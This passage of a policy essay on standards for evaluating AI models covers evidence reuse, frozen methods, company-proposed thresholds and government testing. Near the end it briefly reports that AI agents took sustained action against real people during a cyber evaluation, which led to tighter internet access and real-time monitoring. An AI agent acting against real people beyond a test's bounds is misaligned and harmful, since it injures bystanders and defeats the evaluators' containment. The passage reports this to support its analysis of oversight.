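Five years is still too long for a rule about one model, so the standard should contain rules that stay valid when models change. For example, the rule that timeouts count as unproved will be as useful in ten years as today. The developer then produces new evidence for each version of the model. With 20 machines, the rail classifier's developer could rerun all 2,000 photos in less than 17 hours, even if every photo took the full ten minutes.

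Computer security has moved in this direction. A Common Criteria evaluation takes about a year on average, but one of Ferreira and colleagues' interviewees described software that companies rebuild daily or even hourly. To cut certification from years to months, the people behind Common Criteria have been replacing much of the paperwork with tests specified for each kind of product.

This answer works less well for the capability test, because its tasks go out of date along with the models. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluation methods and tools to advance alongside longer-term standards, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the interim methods as already accepted.

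### Early credit may freeze a weak method

Once a standard accepts a method, companies buy tools for it, train their staff in it and have less reason to look for anything better. The first method accepted may also be a poor one, since consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The committee can reduce this risk by permitting a technique without requiring it, and by giving credit for establishing a claim instead of for using a particular tool. For example, NIST used results from 22 frontier models to illustrate a statistical approach that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current ones. A standard would exclude this approach if it prescribed one of the current formulas, but would allow it if it instead required an uncertainty estimate and a justification of the method.

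One of Ferreira and colleagues' interviewees feared that if certification fell behind technology, "everyone's gonna get waivers and no one's gonna care". If many applicants ask for the same exception, the standard may have fallen behind, and the committee should bring its review forward.

It should also keep some of the old tests going. The rail classifier's developer could still run noise tests on a random 5% of the proved photos (85 photos). If a permitted change alters a photo's label, the proof for that photo was wrong or one of its assumptions failed. Without this comparison, the committee would have little evidence at the review about what the technique misses.

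### A general-purpose model is not an aircraft part

A good reason not to copy aviation's rules for dividing up evidence is that an aircraft computer does one job for decades, while people use a general-purpose model for things its developer never thought of. According to Ferreira and colleagues, when a manufacturer makes a small change to a certified product, evaluators don't reassess the unchanged parts. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, so none of the old evidence is clearly safe to keep.

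Aviation also had a better starting point than frontier AI. Moy and Ledinot point out that, as of 2013, no fatality since DO-178B came out in 1992 had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. Requiring a new technique to be "at least as good as" the existing tests was therefore a demanding threshold. For frontier models, a new test could be better than the existing ones and still be too weak to rely on.

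The procedure can still handle both kinds of product because it doesn't assume they deserve the same credit. The rail classifier has a fixed task and a measurable range of noise, so proofs can replace some of its tests. The language model has neither, so a clean result only saves someone from repeating the same tasks. If the procedure gives general-purpose models as much credit as simple classifiers, a committee should suspect that somebody stated the claim too broadly.

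### Companies with the best data may shape the threshold

The companies that build frontier models know most about how those models perform, and they have begun to propose standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. Such proposals can be useful, but a company can propose a threshold it already knows its model will pass. If its model breaks into 0.6% of test networks and a competitor's into 0.9%, a limit of 0.75% may seem neutral to a committee that hasn't seen either figure.

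This is another reason to let legislators or regulators set the acceptable level of risk. Any company that proposes a threshold should disclose all its relevant results, including the failures. Independent teams should then repeat some of the tests on models from several companies.

These rules won't remove the companies' influence, since they still decide how much access most outside teams get. If only one company's data supports a threshold and no one else can check it, the committee should publish the method without one.

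### Regulators could run the tests themselves

A government tester has no product to sell and can keep the test questions secret. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes that the law require government testing of the most advanced models before release, building on practices industry has already developed.

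For a small number of frontier models, this is better than relying on companies' own tests, but many regulators would need more power and capacity than they have now. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It also had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents took sustained action against real people during a test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

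Regulators can't test every rail classifier and hiring tool before it goes on sale, but they could run some of the independent pilots and repeat a sample of companies' proofs and tests.

The procedure would still be necessary if a government did the testing. If a regulator ran the same 400 tasks and saw no break-ins, the 0.75% limit would depend on the same assumptions. The regulator should state its claim and assumptions as a company would, and let an independent team check its tools.
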